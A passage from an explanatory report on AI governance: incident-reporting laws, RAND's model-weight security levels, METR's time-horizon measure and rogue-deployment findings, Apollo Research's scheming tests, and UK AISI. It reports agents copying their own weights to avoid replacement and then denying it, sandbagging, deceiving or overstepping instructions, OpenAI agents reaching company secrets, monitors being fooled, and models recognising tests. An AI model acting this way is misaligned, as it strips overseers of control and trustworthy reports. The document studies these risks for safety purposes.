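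McGregor wants governments to start with security incidents, because governments already have ways to share information about software vulnerabilities and companies object less. He sees H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, as a possible federal route. The bill would define the main terms and begin with voluntary reporting. His plan is politically realistic, but most of the accidents in this section had nothing to do with security, so the system would have to expand to cover them.

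### Reporting duties in California and New York

Two US states have already passed mandatory reporting laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents.

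New York's three-day deadline is better for containing a danger that is still spreading. It is less useful for learning from the incident, because by then a company may know what its model did but not why. Air accident investigations often take a year or more, so an early report on an AI incident needs to be followed by a fuller one.

Both laws cover far less than CSET proposed. California's definition includes deaths or injuries that follow the theft of model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Uber crash would not qualify, because the car did not use a frontier model, and neither would the errors in Arkansas or the English test. Hoffmann found that harm has so far been only weakly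 connected to a model's capability, so a law limited to frontier developers will miss most of the accidents CSET studies.

The laws are better suited to events inside AI companies, which journalists rarely see. But most of the agent incidents that Axios reported would probably still fall below California's threshold, because they caused no known harm. By contrast, an airline pilot could report a comparable near miss to NASA.

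California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, although few outsiders can discover one. It exempts the reports from public records requests to protect companies' secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without naming the companies. If the summary describes how the failures happened, other developers can check their own systems for the same faults, but a count of incidents alone would be of little use to them.

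## RAND and the theft of AI models

California's list of critical safety incidents includes deaths that follow the theft of model weights. RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government, studies how to prevent such thefts. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) gave AI companies and governments a common scale for rating attackers and defences. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

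### What a thief gains

A company can watch how its customers use a model and close their accounts, but a thief with the weights escapes this monitoring and the model's safeguards. According to Nevo and colleagues, the thief needs only two other things, the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

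A company also cannot undo the theft of a model, because it cannot make the thief delete the stolen copy and may never learn how many others exist.

Even so, weights are easier to protect than most secrets. They can take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and copying them is slow enough to give a company time to notice. Most employees who work with a model also don't need access to the file itself.

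### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues classify attacks by the attackers' resources. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which should stop attacks of that class and all weaker ones.

| Class and level | People | Time | Budget (up to) | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
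| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| 4 | 100, with state support | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Insiders are in class 3 even though they may have little money or hacking skill. A senior researcher who already has access can do as much damage as a criminal gang that has to break in, and defending against either costs about the same.

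A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most class 4 operations, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that a system can stop most class 5 operations. The scale also classifies attackers partly by how many skilled people they have and how many months they can work. Government tests of AI systems as cyberattackers show that AI agents can now do some of that work, so an attacker with a small budget may belong in a higher class than in 2024.

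### Nine families of attack

The 2024 report lists 38 methods of attack in nine groups. Four groups are ordinary digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, taking over real accounts, defeating the system that controls access, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The fifth group is attacks specific to AI. The other four are eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or blackmailing staff.

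Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against these methods. Stronger defences against one family of methods also don't make up for gaps in another. For example, good encryption is little help if an employee with access takes a bribe.

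The scores describe a single attempt, and attackers can try again. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% chance each time, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the evidence for the top of the scale is weaker. Nevo and colleagues think they may have underestimated states, because many of the national security experts told them that most state attacks never become public.

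### Moving a company from SL2 to SL4

An AI company that has reached SL2 keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them, guards its data centres and logs every sensitive action. Staff log in with physical security keys. These measures are good commercial practice and cause researchers little trouble. But SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, so a researcher with full access could still copy the weights.

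To reach SL3, the company stops giving people direct access to the weights. Researchers work through a restricted program that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company searches its premises for hidden devices, sets traps for intruders and pays an elite outside team to try to steal the weights. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

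Research becomes slower because someone with an unusual experiment may have to wait for an engineer to add a feature to the program and a colleague to approve it. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A better program would ease this conflict, because people who can do their work through it do not need access to the weights themselves.

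At SL4 the company no longer relies on software alone. It isolates the stored weights, bans personal devices nearby and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. If a model takes up one terabyte and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, copying it would take about 116 days. That speed allows more than 10,000 words a second, but a service with millions of users would need many such exits, and each would need guarding. Some of the experts considered these limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

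The company must also vet its investors, maintain four independent layers of security and put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. Managers may find this last requirement the hardest, since the security team could delay a product launch.

There was much more agreement about confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. In 2024 the technology was not ready for this use. Irregular, a firm whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, has since published a paper with Anthropic on how to design such systems.

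### Security at the leading developers

In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, a security specialist said that companies do not publicly state which of RAND's levels they meet. The specialist estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a determined state could probably steal most frontier models.

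Anthropic has disclosed more than most developers. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the company's own ASL-3 standard, which differs from SL3 despite the similar name. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that ASL-3 covers: criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that do not tailor their attacks to one target. The review criticises Anthropic for not setting a measurable security threshold.

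Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 standard that month. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026), the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers, but from 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop a senior researcher who decides to steal the weights, so ASL-3 appears weaker on this point.

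Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the company still commits to ASL-3 whatever its competitors do, but now only recommends SL4 to the industry as a whole. The old policy required equivalent security once models became capable enough. Anthropic argues that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to less careful ones.

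Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, largely accept this argument and prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic has also started two ambitious research projects, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). It keeps parts of the roadmap secret to avoid helping attackers.

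### Whether research can continue at SL5

Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, and the model must be stored with no connection to the outside world except when it is serving users. If an important system broke down, engineers could not plug in an outside device to repair it. The experts disagreed about whether any of this was necessary. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

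Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argued in 2026 that SL5 was still not possible. RAND has become more optimistic, at least about data centers that only run trained models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes building these to SL5, with connections that carry data in only one direction and critical components that engineers check with mathematical proofs. RAND says proven technology is enough to build them today.

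RAND recommends these buildings for national security, emergency services and pilot projects because they would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. They could suit a government office that uses the same model for months, but they would suit a research team much less well because it constantly changes its models and software. RAND's proposal is therefore a good answer to people who say that nobody can run a model at SL5, but it does not show that a company could develop one there without falling behind. The next steps are detailed design and a prototype.

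Protecting ideas would disrupt research even more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the methods that companies use to improve their models. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some of these methods are simple enough to explain in a short conversation, so securing servers does not protect them.

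Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. At level 4, a company would restrict staff's foreign travel, require them to report relationships and ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At level 5, it would ban remote work on the most sensitive ideas and might house staff on site. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered the strictest physical measures essential, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted they were worthwhile. At most companies, these rules would probably drive away the researchers whose ideas they are meant to protect.

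A stolen idea is also less immediately dangerous than stolen weights. It can improve many future models, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to build them. A company could therefore reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and a lower level for its ideas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow.

Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, because competitors would bear the same costs. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025) sets out four options:

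- The government sets and enforces standards for high-risk developers.
- The government authorises developers whose models its agencies may use.
- An industry body certifies companies.
- Companies regulate themselves, with more intelligence and technical help from the government.

Enforced standards would deal with Anthropic's objection most directly, though a US rule would not bind developers in China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends one that starts with current best practice and gets stricter in stages. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations.

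### Known leaks and break-ins

Nevo and colleagues know of at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and a second that may qualify. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. In both cases the weights leaked through people the company had allowed to use them, which supports RAND's emphasis on insiders.

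Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in 2026 without stealing it. According to a Bloomberg report cited in techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, they guessed the model's online address using information exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data. One of them also had access through contract work. Anthropic could cut off this access afterwards, which it could not have done if they had copied the model's weights.

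A company's own AI agents can also breach its systems. In 2026 OpenAI's agents got into the company's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). RAND's 2024 scale classifies attackers by the human resources they have and has no separate class for a model that attacks the company running it.

These cases do not show how often people try to steal weights. A spy would copy the file and leave the original in place, so the company might not notice, and a company that did notice might keep the theft secret.

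### Copying a model through its answers

A rival may not need to steal a model's weights to copy what it can do. In distillation, developers send a model a huge number of questions and train their own model to imitate the answers. RAND's 2024 report includes this among the attacks specific to AI. The imitation has different weights, but it can save the rival much of the cost of research.

In April 2026, a White House memorandum described "industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distill US models (quoted in Center for a New American Security, 2026). In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT and Gemini, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge (International Business Times UK, *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT*, 2026).

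Companies often hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, partly because it is valuable for training an imitation of the model, a practice called distillation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes an OpenAI flaw that let researchers at Xint move this reasoning between models. The flaw could have made distillation cheaper, but that doesn't show that anyone used it for this purpose.

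Critics can fairly say that a company that guards its weights at great expense but sells unlimited answers is protecting only part of what it owns. But distillation has disadvantages for the rival. It takes many requests, which the company may be able to notice and block, and SL3 already includes limits on how much one account can ask. The rival also sees only the answers that the safeguards allow. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon would learn much less from a model's refusals than from its weights. A rival also can't use a public service to distill a model that the company has kept for internal use.

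Distillation weakens the commercial case for securing model weights more than it weakens the safety case. A rival company may be satisfied with a good imitation, but a state that wants the most dangerous capabilities of an unreleased model still has reason to steal the weights.

### Whether open-weight models make security pointless

Another objection is that nobody needs to steal a model if a similar one is free. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose open-weight models are highly capable in areas such as coding and reasoning. Nevo and colleagues agree that securing individual copies of a model is pointless once its weights are public. They exclude such models from their recommendations and argue that before releasing a model, a developer should decide whether its risks justify controlling access.

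The objection is strong for models that are no better than the open ones, but much weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has. Even if open models will catch up in a year, keeping the better model secure until then gives software companies time to fix the flaws it can find, and health authorities time to prepare. A company could therefore spend most on protecting its newest models and relax the rules as open models catch up. This would also limit the harm to research, though researchers most want to work on the newest models.

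### RAND's AI security centre and its funders

RAND's work on model theft is now part of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which RAND formed from two earlier centres. One of them, the Meselson Center, produced the 2024 report. Steph Guerra directs CAST, and Erich Devendorf leads its AI security work, according to RAND's *Staff* page.

CAST also studies computing power, AI's demand for electricity and the biological risks that RAND examined in its 2023 planning exercise. CAST and METR run a project called Canary, which evaluates frontier models and does biosecurity research. RAND's wider work on AI includes 2025 reports on how to counter a rogue AI and on the race to build artificial general intelligence, both listed in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation*.

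RAND gets most of its money from the US government. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year, after some deductions. Federal agencies supplied about 71% of this, including large sums from the military, while the private sector supplied less than 1%. RAND therefore depends far less on AI companies than SecureBio does, but it is closer to one of the governments competing over AI.

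Philanthropy matters more for CAST, which chooses much of its own research and funds it partly with donations. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $6 million that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, allocated to one of CAST's predecessors. It gave another $10.5 million in October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The last two gifts paid for several programmes, including policy training and a centre for research on China. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists another $1 million in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

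Open Philanthropy made its gifts as part of a programme on the risks of advanced AI, so it had an interest in the subject before RAND began the research. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and it has also published results that make AI look less dangerous, including those of its 2023 biology exercise.

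## METR, Apollo Research and loss of control

METR and Apollo Research study attacks by a company's own models, which RAND's scale leaves out. METR mostly measures whether an AI system could do serious harm on its own (capability), while Apollo Research mostly tests whether it would try (propensity). Loss of control becomes a serious danger only when a system has both, since a weak agent that tries to escape is easy to catch.

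Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR in 2022 as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a US nonprofit. The team became independent in December 2023. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research is a London group that Marius Hobbhahn co-founded in 2023.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure compares AI agents with people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing share trades takes eight hours.

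METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks. A task's length is the time a person needs to complete it, usually averaged over several successful attempts. AI agents then try the same tasks, and a program scores their work. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so an agent that can do a two-hour task may finish it in minutes.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. The formula in a March 2026 note from METR (2026) can be written as:

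p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls. The time horizon is h, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For an agent with a time horizon of one hour and a β of 1, the curve gives:

| Length of task | Chance of success (%) |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 |
| 1 hour | 50 |
| 4 hours | 20 |

The same agent has an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 50% horizons were about five times as long as their 80% horizons.

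A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

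In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, at around 50 minutes. They estimated that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Why one hour and 27 hours are not on the same line

Progress has since been faster. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

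It is tempting to draw a line from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That would be 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is not METR's figure. The line would be misleading anyway because the two numbers come from different sets of tasks, and a model's time horizon depends on the tasks. METR had already shown how much this matters when it revised the original set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for models that had not changed at all:

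| Model | Original tasks (minutes) | Revised tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The new estimates are lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The two trends used slightly different sets of models, and METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones.

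METR needed harder tasks because the best models could already do most of the old ones. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the revised task set. That set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

Even so, the faster pace brings forecasts forward. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. A time horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length around September 2027. This simple calculation assumes that the trend continues and that month-long tasks are just longer versions of the ones METR uses.

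### Disputes about the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human times are too poor to support any conclusion. He calculates that METR had only about three successful attempts per task in its main set, by people recruited largely through its employees' professional contacts. METR paid them by the hour and offered bonuses for speed, but Witkin argues that most would still have earned more by working slowly. In a separate experiment, METR found that the maintainers of its own software fixed problems 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. So a task that METR counts as five hours might take one hour for someone who knows the code.

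METR agrees that its human times are probably too long for experts, and says they are closer to what a new employee or freelancer would need. Its main defence is that such an error would not change the growth rate. If every human time were ten times too long, every time horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. AI would then reach any given time horizon 3.3 doublings later than forecast, which is 23 months at the original pace or 12 months at the latest one.

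Witkin answers that the error probably varies with the length of the task. Expertise may save little of the time a five-minute task takes but most of the time a long one takes, in which case AI has improved more slowly than METR says. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this by recalculating the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, and the doubling time might change if it had. The growth rate is therefore much more reliable than any single model's time horizon, though this only partly answers Witkin's objection.

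### Disputes about the curve and the tasks

The curve sometimes fits the data badly. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but never on tasks of two to four hours. The curve averaged these results into a time horizon of 59 minutes.

METR's Alexander Barry, who wrote the March 2026 note, also found that better performance can lower a model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, but it would have been 9 hours if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When Barry tried several other curves, the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% time horizons rose by up to 100%.

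Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. One test left out every public task, since a model might have seen the answers in training. Most 50% time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from five public research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects the model was simply good at that kind of task.

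Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, he found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been easier than it looked. This doesn't explain the latest growth, since leading models are now well past that range.

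### Whether the trend applies to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The instructions are clear, a program can check the result, nobody else changes things while the model works, and a single mistake rarely ruins the whole task. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Witkin notes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues reply that models were improving at a similar rate on both halves.

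Later results also suggest that automatic scoring overstates AI's abilities. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code that recent agents wrote and that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

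*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The longer figures are estimates that other people derived from general capability scores, so these gaps are stronger evidence against the forecasts than against METR's measurements. They are still a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI.

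Thomas Kwa made much the same point for METR (2026) in January. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A task that needs 98% reliability may not be worth giving to an agent that succeeds half the time. Kwa still stands by the long-run trend on software and research tasks.

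METR has begun to test judgement too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

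AI's uneven progress matters as much to the risk of losing control as the overall trend does. AI is very quickly getting better at tasks with checkable results, such as breaking into a server, but it is weaker at tasks that take judgement, such as staying hidden from investigators for weeks.

### Whether agents could run without permission

METR examined this directly in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It studied the danger of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings under three headings.

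**Ability.** Agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Before the July 2026 incident in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, METR wrote that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

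**Safeguards.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of bad behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard, because they do much of their thinking in written reasoning that monitors can read.

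Putting these together, METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Its evidence dates from February and March 2026, and models have improved a great deal since.

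Evidence about motive is the hardest to interpret. An agent that cheats to finish a task has no obvious reason to continue once the task is over, but one with a hidden long-term aim might wait for a better chance. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of propensity and to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. Apollo Research relies on such tests because a system that hides its aims may never reveal them in ordinary use.

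### Apollo Research's tests for scheming

Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to comply. It differs from the cheating in CheatBench, where an agent takes a shortcut on its task. A scheming model might do every task perfectly until it had an opportunity to pursue those aims, so good behaviour would be weak evidence that it was safe.

Apollo tests for this by putting models in situations where they have the opportunity to do it. In one of its 2024 experiments, Apollo told an agent to promote renewable energy and gave it access to a company's files. The files included a memo saying that the company would replace the agent with a model that put profit first. In some runs, the agent copied what it believed were its own weights onto the new model's server, then denied being able to do so when its managers asked. The server and the memo were fictional. In many of these tests, Apollo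 had also told the agent to achieve its goal at all costs. The tests therefore show that models were capable of scheming when they had a strong reason, but they are weaker evidence of how often models would do it unprompted.

In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which describes an attempt to train the behaviour away. They could not measure hidden aims directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, a model might answer chemistry questions wrongly on purpose after reading that the company would not release a model that scored too well.

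Researchers taught OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini a short set of written principles, including a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They then ran the models through 26 tests that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained.

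### Models that recognise tests

Apollo and OpenAI could not rule out that part of the thirtyfold reduction came from models recognising the tests, so the reduction may be smaller outside them. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed such remarks, covert actions became more common, and when they added them, covert actions became rarer.

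A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly 15% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises one test in ten, researchers will measure a rate of 13.5%. If training then teaches it to recognise 97% of tests, they will measure less than 0.5%, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. The actual effect was probably smaller, but it is impossible to tell how much smaller from the rates alone.

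In November 2026, METR published a study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, a temptation planted to see whether the model would take it.

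Models can behave better when they recognise a test, but agents in CheatBench that suspected a test of honesty cheated more often. Either way, the measured rate of misbehaviour is a poor guide to what a model will do in real use.

Researchers can make tests more realistic, but developers will then be training models that are better at noticing small signs of a test. They can also study real use, as METR did when it collected incidents from companies, but these include only behaviour that somebody caught. Reading the model's reasoning is a third option, but it works only while models write down what they are really thinking, and METR has some evidence that models can learn to control what they write there. In an experiment, after a small amount of training, four models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning 8.8% of the time, up from 2.9%, on tasks unlike those in the training.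 That is still low, so reading the reasoning remains one of the better checks for now.

### How the results reach decisions

The results affect decisions mainly through developers' safety frameworks, which are policies where a company says which capabilities or events would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Faster progress matters for loss of control because it leaves people less time to test each model and fix the problems they find.

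Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will have met the threshold when its models are improving at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In November 2026 Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. That week METR published an investigation which suggested that AI might be doubling the company's rate of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the investigation, read it as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

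Outsiders cannot easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe which important evidence was missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

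METR has less access in an ordinary pre-release evaluation. METR (2026) studied Claude Mythos 5.2 through the interface that programmers use, and also drew on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR did this work unpaid. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final text.

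METR now thinks that assessing a whole company regularly is more useful than assessing one model on the day of its release. Companies may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a rogue deployment could begin during that time. METR has also tested companies' defences, and its October 2026 review of OpenAI found gaps in how the company monitored its internal agents.

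## The UK AI Security Institute and government testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does much of the same work as METR and Apollo Research, but it is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It works with police and national security specialists and reports to the officials who decide policy.

Britain founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical staff. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* now describes the institute as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

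In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that dropping bias would leave many harms to people unaddressed. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Its research on loss of control continued largely unchanged, but a recruitment tool that discriminates against women, for example, is now outside its remit.

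### Six risk areas

AISI looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and that the most advanced AI makes much worse. It also asks whether a government-backed research body is the best one to work on the solution. In its research agenda, this leads to six areas:

| Area | The risk | Example of AISI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People use AI to attack computer systems | Simulated company networks |
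| Dual-use science | Scientific ability also helps people do harm | Comparing lab instructions that novices write with and without AI |
| Criminal misuse | AI helps with crimes such as fraud | Counting how often models answer criminal requests |
| Autonomous systems | AI does harm without meaningful human oversight | Testing whether a model could copy itself across the internet |
| Societal resilience | Widespread use of AI disrupts the economy or society | Studying which tasks people give to AI agents |
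| Human influence | AI manipulates, persuades or deceives people | Experiments on political persuasion |

AISI doesn't describe its dual-use science work in the agenda because the work is sensitive. Outsiders therefore have to take more of it on trust than they do with SecureBio, which publishes some of its tests.

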